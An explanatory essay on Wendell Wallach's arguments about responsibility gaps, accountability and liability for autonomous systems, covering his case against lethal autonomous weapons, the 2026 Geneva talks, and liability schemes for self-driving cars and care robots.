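# Wendell Wallach on responsibility gaps and human accountability for autonomous systems

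## What is a responsibility gap, and what does Wallach argue about it?

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame. The term dates from the early 2000s, when philosophers started to worry about machines that learn from experience and behave in ways their makers neither programmed nor foresaw. The worry now covers autonomous systems generally, meaning machines or programs that start actions with little or no ongoing human involvement, such as a self-driving car or a weapon that selects its own targets. Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale University, thinks society should not tolerate such gaps and that some person or corporation must answer for any harm a machine does.

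Wallach founded and ran two computer consulting companies before he came to the subject. Carnegie Council's page *Wendell Wallach* lists him as emeritus chair of Technology and Ethics Studies at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. He and Colin Allen wrote *Moral Machines*, about whether engineers could build machines that take moral considerations into account. His later book, *A Dangerous Master* (2015), is about keeping the adoption of new technology at a pace people can manage.

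### Blame, explanation and payment

People use "responsible" to mean several different things, including moral responsibility, accountability and liability. Suppose a tenant lights a candle and goes out, and the candle starts a fire that destroys both the tenant's flat and the neighbour's. The tenant is morally responsible, which means being a fitting target of praise or blame for what happened, so the neighbour has good reason to resent the tenant. The tenant is also accountable, which means owing the neighbour an explanation and having to face the consequences. The tenant may also be liable, which means having a legal duty to compensate for a harm, for example by paying for the neighbour's furniture, or to bear a penalty for it.

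All of this usually falls on the same person, but not always. Suppose the candle exploded even though its maker had bought good wax and tested every batch. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness or intent, the maker still pays. So the victim can be compensated even when nobody is to blame. This is easy to forget when reading the literature on responsibility gaps, because its founding paper deliberately does not separate moral from legal responsibility.

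### How learning machines open a gap

Blame normally requires control and knowledge. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control. A nurse who injects a drug from a mislabelled bottle has control but lacks knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions, splitting control into causal influence on the outcome and the freedom to choose otherwise.

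Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied these conditions to machines that learn. He began with the example of a candle, which doesn't learn. If you use one properly and burn your house down, he wrote, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual separates the two cases (for a candle, this is just the common understanding of what candles do). By describing how the device will behave, the manual passes control, and with it responsibility, from the maker to the user.

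People are less responsible when they have less of that control. Matthias imagined a NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician, and in Matthias's view we would not blame anyone else either. Society pays the cost through taxes or insurance.

Matthias gives the example of a robot pet that learns, an advanced version of Sony's AIBO whose software varies its gait to improve performance. Galloping turns out to save the battery, so the robot gallops, and one day it runs into a small child and injures him. The parents switched the robot on but had no particular reason to expect it to gallop, and the manufacturer wrote the learning procedure but did not program the gait.

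Matthias thought that more thorough testing by the manufacturer would not help. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, not as a list of rules that an engineer could read and correct. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, makes matters worse because the program keeps changing while people are using it. Engineers may be able to prove that a learning lift system will eventually approach the shortest average waiting time, but it can still leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour and make him miss an expensive meeting. Such errors are part of how the system learns, so a designer could not rule them all out without also preventing it from learning. A human supervisor cannot always step in either, because some machines work too fast to follow or have information that the supervisor lacks.

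Matthias concluded that there is a growing class of machine actions for which we cannot justly blame anyone, because nobody has enough control over what such a machine does, and it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control. He did not think giving up the machines was realistic, since tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis had become too complicated for simpler programs.

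The argument is more convincing about particular events, such as the gallop or the half-hour wait, than about the decision to put the machine into use. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Another of his examples seems to me to count against his conclusion, or at least the broadest reading of it. In that example, a program diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, and its designer has accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers.

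That designer cannot know which healthy patients will be told they are ill, but knows that some will be and chose that tradeoff. Matthias thought the designer was still not to blame, so long as the machine's limits were clear beforehand. But the designer does seem to have both control and knowledge when choosing the design, and Wallach's argument is about such choices.

### Wallach's principle

Wallach set out the argument on 20 May 2013, at a conference in Arizona on the governance of emerging technologies. The talk was Wallach's *Engineering for Responsibility* (2013). He did not number his steps, but they separate fairly cleanly:

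1. A human agent, whether a person or a corporation, is responsible, and potentially accountable and liable, for the harms that come from deploying any technology.
2. Autonomous systems make that agent hard to identify, because their behaviour in new situations is hard to predict and because many people have a hand in building them.
3. Robotics promises large benefits, so its supporters have reason to ask for lower liability to help the industry grow, and will go on asking.
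4. Society should therefore reinforce the principle in step 1 for new robotic systems, and not relax it.

Wallach calls relaxing the core principle "dilution of responsibility." He would tolerate some dilution for a short time, provided that the principle itself remained in place.

Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims that evidence could support or undermine. Step 1 is a moral claim, though Wallach's term "foundational principle" makes it sound like a description of how things already work. As a description it is a little too strong, because in the Mars technician case nobody much minds that no one is held responsible. Step 4 is also a moral claim, and it follows from the other three only if we also assume that keeping the principle is worth whatever innovation it slows down. Wallach plainly believes this, but his slides don't defend it separately.

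Wallach and Matthias both think that complex systems will surprise their designers, but they draw different conclusions. Matthias argues that when we cannot control a machine, we cannot blame people for what it does. Wallach starts from the demand that somebody be answerable and concludes that we should not deploy machines for which nobody could be. In a later interview, Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), he said that systems whose activities humans do not understand or cannot control are "beyond acceptable", and that those who put systems into service should be accountable for anything the systems do. He and Matthias differ mainly over whether a society can turn down a useful machine. Matthias assumed it would not, while Wallach thinks it sometimes must, even though refusing could do serious harm, for instance in a rural clinic with a diagnosis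 program and no pathologist.

The second half of step 2 raises a different difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. When many people contributed to an outcome, it is hard to find who is responsible for it. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and feeble follow-up of accident reports all played a part. The engineers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the case, found it hard to blame any single person. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, many of those involved could have acted differently, so it would be a mistake to infer that no one was morally responsible.

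Wallach's slides include a set of rules for computing artefacts that takes the same position. Under these rules, shared responsibility is "not a zero-sum game", so one engineer's share does not shrink because a hundred others joined the project. This answers the problem of many hands fairly well, but it does little to answer Matthias, because the rules make people answerable only for effects they could reasonably foresee, and the robot pet's gallop was supposed to be an effect that nobody could foresee.

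### The Global Hawk accident

The only specific accident on Wallach's slides involves a Global Hawk, a large unmanned surveillance aircraft that follows a pre-programmed plan from taxi to landing. On 6 December 1999, one landed safely at Edwards Air Force Base in California, then ran off the runway and collapsed its nose, at a cost of 5.3 million dollars. Wallach (2017), in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, used the case to illustrate what happens when people and software both choose courses of action. He wrote that operators make mistakes when they misjudge what a partly intelligent machine is about to do.

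According to *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the aircraft's test programme, a temperature problem in the electronics bay forced the aircraft to return early, and congestion at the base then caused it to switch to a secondary contingency plan. Nobody had validated the taxi commands in that plan, and the crew did not know that one of them set a speed of 155 knots, close to 180 miles an hour.

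Williams (2006) explained in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* that the planning software inserted 155 knots, the aircraft's descent speed, whenever two consecutive points on the route differed in altitude by more than a set amount. The software's developers had not anticipated that two points on the ground might differ by that much. The crew told the aircraft to taxi, and it accelerated until it could not make a turn.

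So the operators did misunderstand what the aircraft was about to do, but they had little chance of understanding it. An earlier study, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), cites another analyst's finding that the system's status reports were hard to interpret because they came in hexadecimal code.

Accounts of the Global Hawk accident differ on what caused it, and so on who was responsible. Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* reports that the aircraft was "mistakenly commanded" to taxi at that speed, which suggests that a person gave a bad order. Liang (2000), in *Air Force: Software Glitch Caused Global Hawk UAV Mishap*, reported that the same investigators blamed a software glitch. Williams called it a software bug in 2004, but wrote two years later that the software had performed as designed. The RAND study traces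 the accident to mission planning. Planning a single flight could begin 270 days ahead and involve people from many organisations, and test staff were working on five or more plans at a time. The squadron that did much of the planning said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown, and both the contractor and the Air Force programme office knew that the workload exceeded the resources.

That is a fairly pure case of the problem of many hands, not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The software followed a fixed rule that an engineer could have read and corrected, and several people knew that the planning process was under strain. Liability was even simpler, because the programme office kept liability for accidents and responsibility for contingency planning throughout the tests. The case therefore supports a point that matters to Wallach, that an organisation can agree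 in advance to answer for a machine even if blame later proves hard to divide. It does not address machines that rewrite their own rules.

Wallach also argued that when a mixed team of people and software fails, observers usually blame the people, because they think of the software as fixed and expect the humans to adapt. Engineers then propose more autonomy as the solution. But a more sophisticated system is harder for its operators to anticipate, and expecting them to anticipate it anyway adds to their responsibility. His principle requires that someone answer for the harm, but that person need not be the operator.

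By 2016 Wallach was campaigning for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In a Carnegie Council interview, *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he said he was concerned not only about the judgements such weapons make. He restated his broader concern that autonomous entities in general could dilute the principle that a human or corporate agent is responsible and "potentially culpable and liable" for the harms. "Culpable" is stronger than "accountable", the word he used in 2013, because it means deserving blame, and a company can explain a harm and pay for it without having been at fault. The change brings Wallach closer to the claim that Matthias disputed.

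Wallach called the weapons "just the tip of a much broader iceberg". He illustrated the rest with the self-driving car, asking whether technology is moving into the driver's seat of human history. But in the same interview he said the overall moral good of driverless cars was clear, so the threat he had in mind does not depend on the machine being harmful.

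## Why does Wallach say machines must not decide to kill?

Wallach believes that only a moral agent, someone who can tell right from wrong and answer for a choice, should decide to kill a person. He came to the subject in 2010, when he attended a Berlin workshop run by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that wants limits on military robots. In ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, Mark Gubrud recalled presenting a draft of the group's Berlin Statement there and suggesting that a treaty could be based on the dictum "machines shall not decide to kill". Wallach's proposals rest on the same principle, although at first he wanted a presidential order rather than a treaty.

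### The presidential order

According to Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* (2014), Wallach thought of the order while changing planes at Reagan Airport in Washington, when he looked across at the Capitol. His draft began circulating in February 2012. In it, he asked President Obama to declare that letting robots decide to kill would violate existing international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war.

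Wallach's practical reason for going to the White House was that a president could act alone, and the United States might then persuade NATO to follow. In an early interview, Gizmodo's *The Case Against Autonomous Killing Machines*, he dismissed arms control outright because governments had discussed limits on cruise missiles for over three decades without success. He granted that someone could still build the weapons, but he thought a moral principle could be established without certainty that everyone would obey it.

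He also told Gizmodo that international law already requires a human to take direct responsibility for lethal force. By 2017 he had softened this claim, writing in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that something like his principle was arguably implicit in the law but not explicit. The later version is safer, but it makes the order harder to justify, because a president would be announcing an interpretation of the law rather than just citing a rule.

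Part of Wallach's worry was speed. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) sorts robotic weapons by how much people are involved. With a human "in the loop", the weapon fires only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it selects targets and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody takes part. The US Air Force had started to describe its future systems as "on the loop", but Wallach doubted that an operator could always react in time, and an operator who can only override the weapon too late has formal control but little real control.

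Early in 2013, 48 non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for an international ban. Wallach told Yale Scientific that his own proposal was "small potatoes" by comparison, but he thought the United States would not join a ban unless it had an early say. He later supported the ban too, though he still had doubts about enforcement. The Fiscal Times' *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots* (2016) reported that he told a scientific meeting that year that an autonomous weapon might differ from a non-autonomous one by a single line of code.

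### Evil in itself

Wallach claims that autonomous weapons used for offence are *mala in se*, Latin for "evil in themselves". Lawyers contrast such evils with acts that are wrong only because a rule forbids them, such as parking on the wrong side of the street. Wallach compares using these weapons to rape and the use of biological weapons. He made the claim in a 2013 article, *Terminating the Terminator*, and repeated it in 2017. He also used the article's title for chapter 12 of *A Dangerous Master*.

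Wallach says machines must not decide to kill because they lack discrimination, empathy and the capacity for proportional judgement, and because nobody can hold them responsible. Discrimination means telling fighters from civilians, and proportional judgement means weighing likely civilian deaths against the military value of a target. Yale Scientific gives the example of a drone operator who notices a funeral near the target and decides not to strike. A machine in the operator's place would have to recognise the funeral and then judge whether the target's value justified killing the mourners.

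The appeal to empathy resembles an argument that the philosopher Don Howard found in Human Rights Watch's 2012 call for a ban. In Howard's (2021) reconstruction for students of Wallach's book, *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13*, morality requires emotion and computers feel none, so we cannot allow them to make ethical decisions. Wallach's case does not depend on emotion alone, and it would be weaker if it did, because soldiers have killed civilians out of fear and anger.

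Most of these grounds describe abilities that machines currently lack. Better sensors and software might one day let machines distinguish a fighter from a mourner, but something evil in itself should not become acceptable through technical improvement, just as a biological weapon should not become acceptable by being more accurate. So the label "evil in itself" can hold only if it rests mainly on the claim about responsibility.

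### If the machine cannot answer for it

A machine's inability to bear responsibility does not by itself make it immoral to delegate a decision to it. Landmines and guard dogs cannot answer for a death either, and we blame whoever laid the mine or let the dog loose. The conclusion would follow if it were also true that no human can answer for a killing when a machine makes the decision, and that a killing nobody can answer for is wrong.

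Wallach doesn't spell out these premises, and the premise that no human can answer for the killing seems to conflict with his core principle that someone always must. The two are compatible if the principle is a reason not to deploy machines that nobody could answer for, but then he needs to show that nobody could answer for autonomous weapons.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had tried to show exactly this in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, run by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did that would have committed a war crime. Sparrow looked for someone to blame in the pilot's place:

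- **The designer** may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and cannot predict all the choices of a machine that learns.
- **The commander** sent the aircraft but did not choose the target, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less fair it is to blame the commander.
- **The machine** cannot suffer, so we cannot punish it, and Sparrow thought that holding something responsible requires being able to punish it.

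Sparrow held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow seems to let the commander off too easily. A commander who knows that a weapon will sometimes pick the wrong people, and sends it anyway, has chosen to risk other people's lives. The designer of Matthias's cancer program made the same kind of choice. But war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and a commander who trusted a well-tested machine did not intend to bomb men who were surrendering. We might blame the commander for recklessness, but nobody would be guilty of the crime that the pilot would have committed. The responsibility gap is probably real, though narrower than Sparrow thought.

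Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, rather than who is responsible. An army that protected its own soldiers by exposing civilians to more danger would fail that standard, but they thought some robots would meet it. On this view, using a robot could be permissible even if it wrongly killed someone and nobody was to blame. Similarly, we accept that if a freak storm brings down a bridge built to a sensible standard, there may be nobody to blame, and opening it was not wrong. Simpson and Müller still thought the public had a responsibility to regulate how companies design and make the robots.

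This is a good reply to Sparrow, and it weakens Wallach's argument if that argument is about who gets blamed afterwards. But Wallach's principle that "only moral agents should make life and death decisions about humans" can also be read as a claim about who makes the decision, whatever happens later. Perhaps a person facing death is owed a decision by someone who understands what death is. A fair distribution of risk doesn't answer that claim. But the claim needs its own defence, because the point about responsibility doesn't support it, and anyone defending it would have to explain why being killed by a careless soldier is better than being spared by a careful machine.

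### Can anyone test a weapon that learns?

Simpson and Müller's standard assumes that somebody can measure how risky a weapon is. Wallach doubts it, and his reasons are more concrete than his appeal to intrinsic evil. He put them to governments in Geneva in April 2016, and *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* sets them out:

1. No reasonable set of tests covers every situation, and complex systems occasionally behave in ways that nobody anticipated.
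2. Each software fix or new feature can change a system's behaviour, so testers have to start again. Only a few states can afford such testing at all, and no military can keep it up for weapons that it upgrades continually.
3. A learning system changes without any engineer touching it. A new task can alter how it performs the old ones, and learning can even alter the algorithm that does the learning.
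4. Retesting a system that never stops learning is therefore impossible, because the version that passed the test is no longer the version in the field.

Engineers use formal verification to prove mathematically that some programs behave as specified. Wallach judged the existing methods inadequate for systems that learn or plan in complicated social settings, but he left open whether better methods would come.

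An army could avoid the fourth step by freezing the software before testing, so that it deploys the same weapon it tested. It would still face incomplete tests and constant upgrades. The argument is therefore very strong against weapons that keep learning in the field, but weaker against those that stop learning before deployment.

Wallach also thought that combat would never yield statistics as convincing as those for driverless cars. Simulations might show a weapon outperforming soldiers, but real accidents in battle are hard to count and compare.

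Wallach uses the standard definition of risk, the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, so the same error rate is a greater risk in a more powerful weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 missions. If it carries a machine gun and each error kills five people, the expected toll is 0.0005 deaths per mission. If it carries a nuclear warhead and each error kills 500,000, the expected toll is 50 deaths per mission with the same software. Wallach concluded that states must prohibit autonomous systems that can launch nuclear weapons, and he called it foolhardy to deploy weapons that can alter their own programming. He expected military planners to accept the risks of less powerful weapons. Even if the testing argument fully succeeds, it therefore supports a narrower ban than the claim that letting machines decide to kill is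 evil in itself.

### Arkin's objection

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for a clearer view before it shoots, and it does not panic or take revenge. Arkin had reason to think the human standard was low. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that everyone should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He did not claim that current robots were good enough, and he preferred a moratorium to a permanent ban.

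Wallach called this a conjecture and replied that the hope of moral machines should not distract anyone from limiting the harm machines can do now. He added that if robots ever become ethical actors that can bear responsibility, we can start to debate whether they are still machines.

That reply overlooks that Arkin's robot does not have to be an ethical actor. It might follow the rules more reliably than a frightened young soldier without being responsible for its actions, and Wallach's principle would then forbid the option that kills fewer civilians. He gives two better answers elsewhere in the same article. We may never have good evidence that the robot is safer, and a country that can fight without losing its own troops may start more wars, which could outweigh a lower rate of wrongful deaths in each battle. Both answers rest on predictions, though, and Wallach should not need them if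 such machines are wrong in themselves.

### A principle before a definition

By 2017 Wallach had seen diplomats argue for years about what "autonomy" means. British delegates, as he summarised their position, reserved the word for nearly humanlike machines, which would exclude almost any weapon an army could buy. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted any machine that performs a task without immediate human intervention as autonomous. In his ten-point plan, Wallach therefore asks states to agree first on the moral principle that machines should not make life and death decisions, and to settle the borderline cases afterwards.

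The same trouble affects "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Nearly every state in the talks adopted it, but it can mean anything from a commander approving a kill before launching the weapon to a person approving each target as it comes up. Wallach wants the stricter version, in which designated military personnel would have to authorise each attack in real time. Neither an order given in advance nor an operator on the loop would be enough.

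He illustrates the difference with Big Dog, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Someone loads it with explosives and sends it to an enemy outpost by satellite navigation. While it is walking, the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital. Under the loose definition, a human controlled the attack. The strict definition requires someone to look at the site before the explosives go off, even though Big Dog isn't intelligent. But Wallach recognises that a commander often cannot redirect a cruise missile after launch either. A rule that covers Big Dog may therefore also cover cruise missiles, which states will not give up.

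The plan allows exceptions. Systems such as the American Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome already shoot down incoming missiles, and Wallach would keep them. He thought states would probably also accept autonomous weapons that protect refugees, and perhaps some that attack only unmanned submarines. He left open whether to permit autonomous weapons in combat zones with no civilians.

The missile and submarine exceptions cause no difficulty, because those weapons do not target people. The refugee exception is a problem because a machine that guards a camp by shooting at attackers makes life and death decisions about humans, and Wallach's principle makes no exception for good causes. Rape is also considered *mala in se*, and nobody proposes exceptions to the rule against it. Calling only offensive weapons *mala in se* helps a little, but a machine still can't be held responsible for a killing, even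 if the person it shot was attacking a camp.

Wallach's last point addresses this better than the term "mala in se" does. He says that whoever asks for an exception, and whoever deploys the weapon, must ensure that it stays controllable and accept accountability for what it does. Critics would no longer have to prove that a weapon is dangerous, which reverses the usual burden of proof. This is also the most practical form of his core principle. But if accountability agreed in advance is enough for the exceptions, then someone can sometimes answer for a death caused by an autonomous weapon. That makes it harder to argue that all the other weapons are evil in themselves because a machine cannot be responsible.

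### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. When Wallach wrote in 2017, 19 states had called for a pre-emptive ban. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that by November 2026 around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. Such rules could fall short of a ban by permitting some autonomous weapons.

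In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", or without saying whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The decision fell to the treaty's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November.

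The talks ended before dawn on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday the text proposed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Early on Saturday Russia still rejected the word "negotiate" and any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", so the delegates removed both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

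An expert group will report in 2028, and any rules it proposes could be binding or optional. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States had asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and that diplomats said Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. The conference's Swiss chair called the deal a significant achievement. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC, 2026).

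As of December 2026, there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and no agreement that there should be one. Wallach had warned that a failure like this could damage the convention's whole approach to arms control, because its members had already failed to ban landmines in the 1990s. Supporters of that ban went outside the convention and wrote their own treaty, which 162 countries had joined by the time of his warning. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons must now do the same.

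The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and they might well stay out of a treaty banning machines that decide to kill. Wallach thought a ban would be worth having even if some states broke it. He pointed out that when Iraq and Syria used chemical weapons despite the ban, other states condemned them and did not follow their example.

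## How would Wallach keep people and companies liable for civilian machines?

Wallach does not want to ban self-driving cars or care robots, so he needs another way to make someone answer for the harm they do. In a 2012 article, excerpted in *Wallach Article on Law, Ethics and Robotics* (Wallach and Allen, 2012), he wrote that society should not excuse the people who design, market and deploy systems from responsibility for what those systems do. Marketing matters because a company can cause harm by overstating what a machine can do.

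In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach (2015) said that the companies producing autonomous devices were already liable "in principle" when things went wrong. He wanted to defend this arrangement, which he thought was eroding. In a 2013 talk, he had proposed three ways to protect it in civilian life: engineers should decide who will answer for harm while they are still designing a system, any dilution of responsibility should be short-lived, and an oversight body should check that lines of responsibility exist for new systems before people start relying on them.

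### Naming someone during design

Engineers already work to specifications, such as a limit on how hot a component may get. Wallach would add a specification for who will be responsible if the system fails. In a talk in about 2018, Wallach said that a company that has to settle this early may avoid designs that could leave it culpable, including some that nobody can properly control or understand.

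One of his examples in that talk was a robot that brings medicine to an elderly person at home, who refuses to take it. If the manufacturer had to say in advance who would be responsible if the patient fell ill without the medicine, it might prefer a robot that phones a nurse to one that learns its own ways of persuading people. The company could predict and defend the phone call.

But the manufacturer could also name the nurse, who may have forty other patients. That would meet the specification while leaving the nurse with the blame and very little control. So the proposal must require that whoever the company names can prevent the harm, a condition Wallach does not spell out. It must also attach a penalty to responsibility, or the company has no reason to choose the safer design.

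Chapter 13 of *A Dangerous Master* adds some engineering tools, which Howard lists as kill switches, value-sensitive engineering, moral machines and resilience engineering. A kill switch lets someone stop a machine that is going wrong. At the book launch, Wallach described a more exotic version, a tiny machine with a component that a known chemical would dissolve. He admitted that such safeguards work only if scientists are responsible enough to build them in. Value-sensitive engineering treats values such as privacy as design requirements. Resilience engineering tries to make systems that can absorb a failure and recover.

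A kill switch gives a person more control, so it is fairer to blame that person for not using it. A moral machine, one that weighs ethical considerations in its choices, might cause less harm, but it does not give us anyone to hold responsible for the harm that remains. Wallach and Allen accepted this in *Moral Machines*. In a passage that Wallach (2010) read to an audience of futurists, they compared such machines to chess programs, which can win tournaments without getting any credit. Moral machines could even widen the responsibility gap, because their designers make fewer of the decisions.

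### The rules for computing artefacts

For the problem of many hands, Wallach borrowed five rules for computing artefacts, which are products that run a computer program. Wallach quoted them in full on his 2013 slides. In brief:

1. People who design, develop or deploy an artefact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects, and they share this responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use it.
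2. One person's responsibility does not shrink because more people become involved.
3. People who knowingly use an artefact are responsible for that use.
4. Acting responsibly requires a reasonable effort to consider the people, institutions and other technology around the artefact.
5. Nobody should deceive users about the artefact or its foreseeable effects.

Suppose a hundred engineers work on a delivery robot, and ten of them know that it cannot detect children in poor light. The robot hits a child at dusk. Under Rule 2, each of the ten is answerable for everything they could foresee, and the company cannot reduce that responsibility by hiring more engineers. The other ninety may not be answerable at all, unless they should have asked about the robot's limits.

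Rule 4 limits how far ignorance can excuse someone. An engineer who never considered where people would use the robot cannot reasonably claim that dusk was unforeseeable. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller recommended the same rules as a guide for self-driving cars, where designers and policymakers have to consider the whole traffic system as well as the individual vehicle.

The rules are about moral responsibility, though, and financial liability works differently. If the child's family needs a million dollars for medical care, ten fully responsible engineers do not owe the family a million each. A court still has to divide the bill or make one party pay it all, and the rules include no method for either.

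### Self-driving cars as an experiment

In his 2016 interview with Carnegie Council, Wallach described putting self-driving cars on the road as largely an experiment. The owner who downloads the software has arguably given informed consent, but a hitchhiker or another driver the car kills has not, and medical researchers could not experiment on people without their consent.

The comparison is a little unfair, because ordinary driving also endangers people who never agreed to it. We let learner drivers practise on public roads, but we usually require them to have insurance. The same reasoning seems to apply to a company that gains experience and profit by exposing strangers to risk. Wallach did not draw that conclusion in the interview. He was more worried that a dramatic death could turn the public against a technology with large benefits.

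Wallach also discussed what a car should do if it can save several children only by driving off a bridge and killing its passenger. He had once proposed an "ethical dial" that would let owners choose whom the car protects. This would make it fairly clear who had made the decision, as his principle seems to require. By 2016 he had dropped the idea, partly because owners might worry that they would be responsible for killing someone else to save themselves. If that worry kept people from buying the cars, far more people could die in ordinary crashes than the dial would ever save. So Wallach was willing to give up some clarity about responsibility to save lives, which makes his position less absolute than his statements of principle suggest.

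### Who pays if nobody was careless?

Strict liability fits Wallach's principle well, because the company accepts the cost of harm before anyone knows how it will happen. A Future of Life Institute article on autonomous weapons gives the example of Volvo, which intended to take full responsibility for accidental harm caused by its self-driving cars.

No-fault insurance is harder to reconcile with keeping people and companies liable. In American states that use it for cars, an insurer pays after a crash even if its own customer caused it. According to *Automobile Accidents Without a Driver* (2018), this cuts litigation and gets money to people quickly. In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007), Wallach predicted that society would probably move to no-fault insurance for artificial systems. He also expected corporations to promote legal personhood for machines too early, to reduce their own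 liability.

Wallach objects that no-fault schemes can pass responsibility to machines "de facto", without anyone deciding that machines should have it. If a fund pays for every accident and nobody asks why it happened, no person has to answer for the machine's behaviour. In 2013 he named no-fault insurance for transport and service robots as one way people would try to lower liability. Yet he has also listed insurance among the tools he prefers to detailed law.

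These views are compatible if manufacturers pay more when their machines cause more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one manufacturer's robots injure ten people a year and a rival's injure forty. If both pay the same flat fee into a fund, the rival saves nothing by improving its robots. If they pay per injury, the rival pays four times as much and has a reason to improve. Victims are paid quickly either way. An insurer could also pay the victim first and then recover the money from the manufacturer.

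ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares liability and no-fault compensation with another option, giving companies immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Wallach's allowance for short-term dilution might cover this immunity if it had an end date. But he has not said how long "short-term" is, and an industry that has set its prices assuming immunity will not want to lose it.

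### The case for lower liability

Peter Norvig of Google gave Wallach and Allen a good example of what worries the industry. In his scenario, computers drive half the cars in the United States, and road deaths fall from about 42,000 a year to 31,000. The manufacturers could be rewarded, or they could face ten thousand lawsuits over the deaths blamed on their cars.

Wallach and Allen replied that every new technology has this problem. A heart drug can lower the overall death rate while its side effects kill some patients, and drug companies get sued, sometimes with good reason. They thought existing laws, insurance and precedents already protected companies from frivolous claims, and that robot makers would ask legislatures for more protection. OpenAI sought such protection in April 2026, when it testified for an Illinois bill to limit when AI labs can be liable, even for "critical harm",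 according to a Wired report reposted by Currier (2026).

The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2016), in *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics*, objected to Wallach's caution more broadly. He considered *A Dangerous Master* the most thoughtful of the recent books critical of technology, but he summed up its message as "Slow down!" and argued that slowing innovation also has serious risks. He thought people mostly learn to manage new technology by trial and error, and he would restrict it in advance only where the harm seemed probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, or close to it.

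Thierer and Wallach disagree less about liability than this suggests. The remedies Thierer recommends for when things go wrong include product-defect law, other injury claims and class actions. If companies don't need permission to experiment, people must rely mainly on those remedies, so Thierer has good reason to want someone to be liable, though he would resist a check before deployment. Wallach's 2012 article also gives a reason to think liability can help innovation, because compromising on safety and responsibility invites disasters, and the reaction to a disaster can hold a technology back irrationally.

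FAI's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) presents evidence that is more awkward for Wallach. It points out that innovative American technologies, including COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media, have very often had limited liability. These cases make it hard to argue that diluting responsibility always ends badly, though they don't show that the limits caused the innovation, because governments may protect industries they already value.

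The law professor Ryan Abbott made a narrower proposal in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018). Human drivers are usually liable only if they were negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person, while manufacturers can face strict liability for defects. Abbott thought this difference discouraged companies from replacing people with safer machines. He argued that once a machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts should judge its actions by the negligence standard too. He also argued that when such machines are common, courts should hold human drivers to the machine's standard.

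Norvig's figures show the appeal of this. If human drivers cause 42,000 deaths, half of them would cause about 21,000, compared with 10,000 for the computers. It does seem odd to apply the tougher rule to the computers when they would kill about half as many people.

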